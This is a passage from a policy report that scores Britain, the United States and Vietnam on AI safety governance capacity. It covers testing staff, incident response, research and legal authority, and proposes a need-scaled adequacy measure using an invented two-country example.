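The table below compares Britain with the United States, where most of the leading Western developers are based, and Vietnam, which has a new AI law and an online portal for incident reports. The American scores for incident response and authority to act are based on California. A range means the evidence allows more than one score, and a question mark means any score from 0 to 3 is possible. Some of the missing facts may be in official documents, and governments may keep others secret.

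| Indicator | Britain | United States | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | 3 | 1–3 | ? |
| Budget | 3 | 1–3 | ? |
| Computing power | 2–3 | ? | ? |
| Access before release | 2 | ? | ? |
| Duty to report incidents | 0, probably | 1 | ? |
| Body that receives reports | ? | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Rehearsed response | ? | ? | ? |
| Research funding | 1–3 | ? | ? |
| Safety researchers | 1–3 | 2–3 | ? |
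| Power to demand information | 0–1 | 1 | ? |
| Power to stop a release | 0–1 | 1 | ? |

Britain's institute has over £15 million for research grants but does not state the period they cover, and other public bodies may also fund safety research. Britain gets 2 for access because the institute obtains models by cooperating with companies. The American range for researchers is a judgement based on the thousands of safety papers in the Beijing index, because the number of papers does not give the number of researchers. Vietnam's planned platform for evaluating Vietnamese-language models will not count towards its score until someone runs tests on it.

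Adding up the lowest and highest possible scores gives a range for each part out of 100:

| Part | Britain | United States | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | 83–92 | 17–100 | 0–100 |
| Incident response | 0–67 | 22–78 | 11–100 |
| Safety research | 33–100 | 33–100 | 0–100 |
| Authority to act | 0–33 | 33 | 0–100 |
| Average | 29–73 | 26–78 | 3–100 |

The ranges for the three countries' averages overlap too much to rank the countries responsibly. Giving every unknown the lowest possible score would put Britain first with 29, but only because Britain publishes more about its testers. Filling the gaps with a median would produce tidier numbers but hide how little is known. Publishing the ranges would at least give governments a reason to release information. For example, Britain could raise its minimum from 29 to 35 by showing that it had held an AI emergency exercise within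 the past two years.

Britain's result is still informative because it combines strong testing with weak legal powers. Kraus notes that the government was still delaying AI legislation in August 2025. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that these include changes to legislation and new incident response. The measures could raise several of Britain's scores, but only once they are in place.

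The institute's position may become harder in the meantime. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as a delicate one, with calls for regulation growing louder. A body that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models has some reason to avoid antagonising them, and a legal right of access would remove that reason.

The scoring favours Britain and the United States. Britain scores highest on staff and budget partly because the thresholds are based on its own institute's figures, and 100 people may be too few to test every important model. The United States is scored as if California's powers covered the whole country. That is reasonable for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, but a developer in another state might face weaker laws. A better method would weight each state's score by its share of the leading developers.

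### Whether countries need equal capacity

A team of ten testers would be tiny for the United States and might be adequate for a country where nobody builds advanced models. One way to allow for this is to divide capacity by need:

adequacy = 100 × testers ÷ testers needed, up to a maximum of 100

In an invented example, every country needs ten testers, plus 40 for each leading AI developer on its territory. Country G has five developers and 105 testers, while country H has no developers and ten testers.

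| | Country G | Country H |
|---|---|---|
| Testers needed | 10 + 5 × 40 = 210 | 10 |
| Testers employed | 105 | 10 |
| Score from 0 to 3 by headcount | 3 | 1 |
| Adequacy | 50 | 100 |

G does better by headcount but worse by adequacy. Adequacy more fairly describes how well each government can oversee the companies it is responsible for. But if three of G's five developers moved abroad, its need would fall to 90 testers and its adequacy would rise to 100 without G hiring anyone. The models would be just as dangerous to G's people, who could still use them or be harmed by their misuse.

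The main argument against scaling by what a country builds is that AI systems cross borders easily, so a country without developers still faces most of the harm and has less influence over the companies. Such a country can partly compensate by sharing the work with others. Canada's and Britain's institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, and several institutes test models together, according to Kraus. An index maker could give H credit for joint tests in which its own staff took part, though not for membership alone.

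Evaluation capacity and the power to stop a release matter most where companies build advanced models, because officials there can act before anyone else is exposed. Incident response capacity should grow with a country's use of AI. A country whose hospitals, banks and power companies rely on foreign AI needs people who can take a report at any hour and disconnect a failing system, even if it has no AI industry. A country's expected contribution to safety research should depend more on its wealth than on how much AI it builds or uses, because researchers anywhere can use published results.
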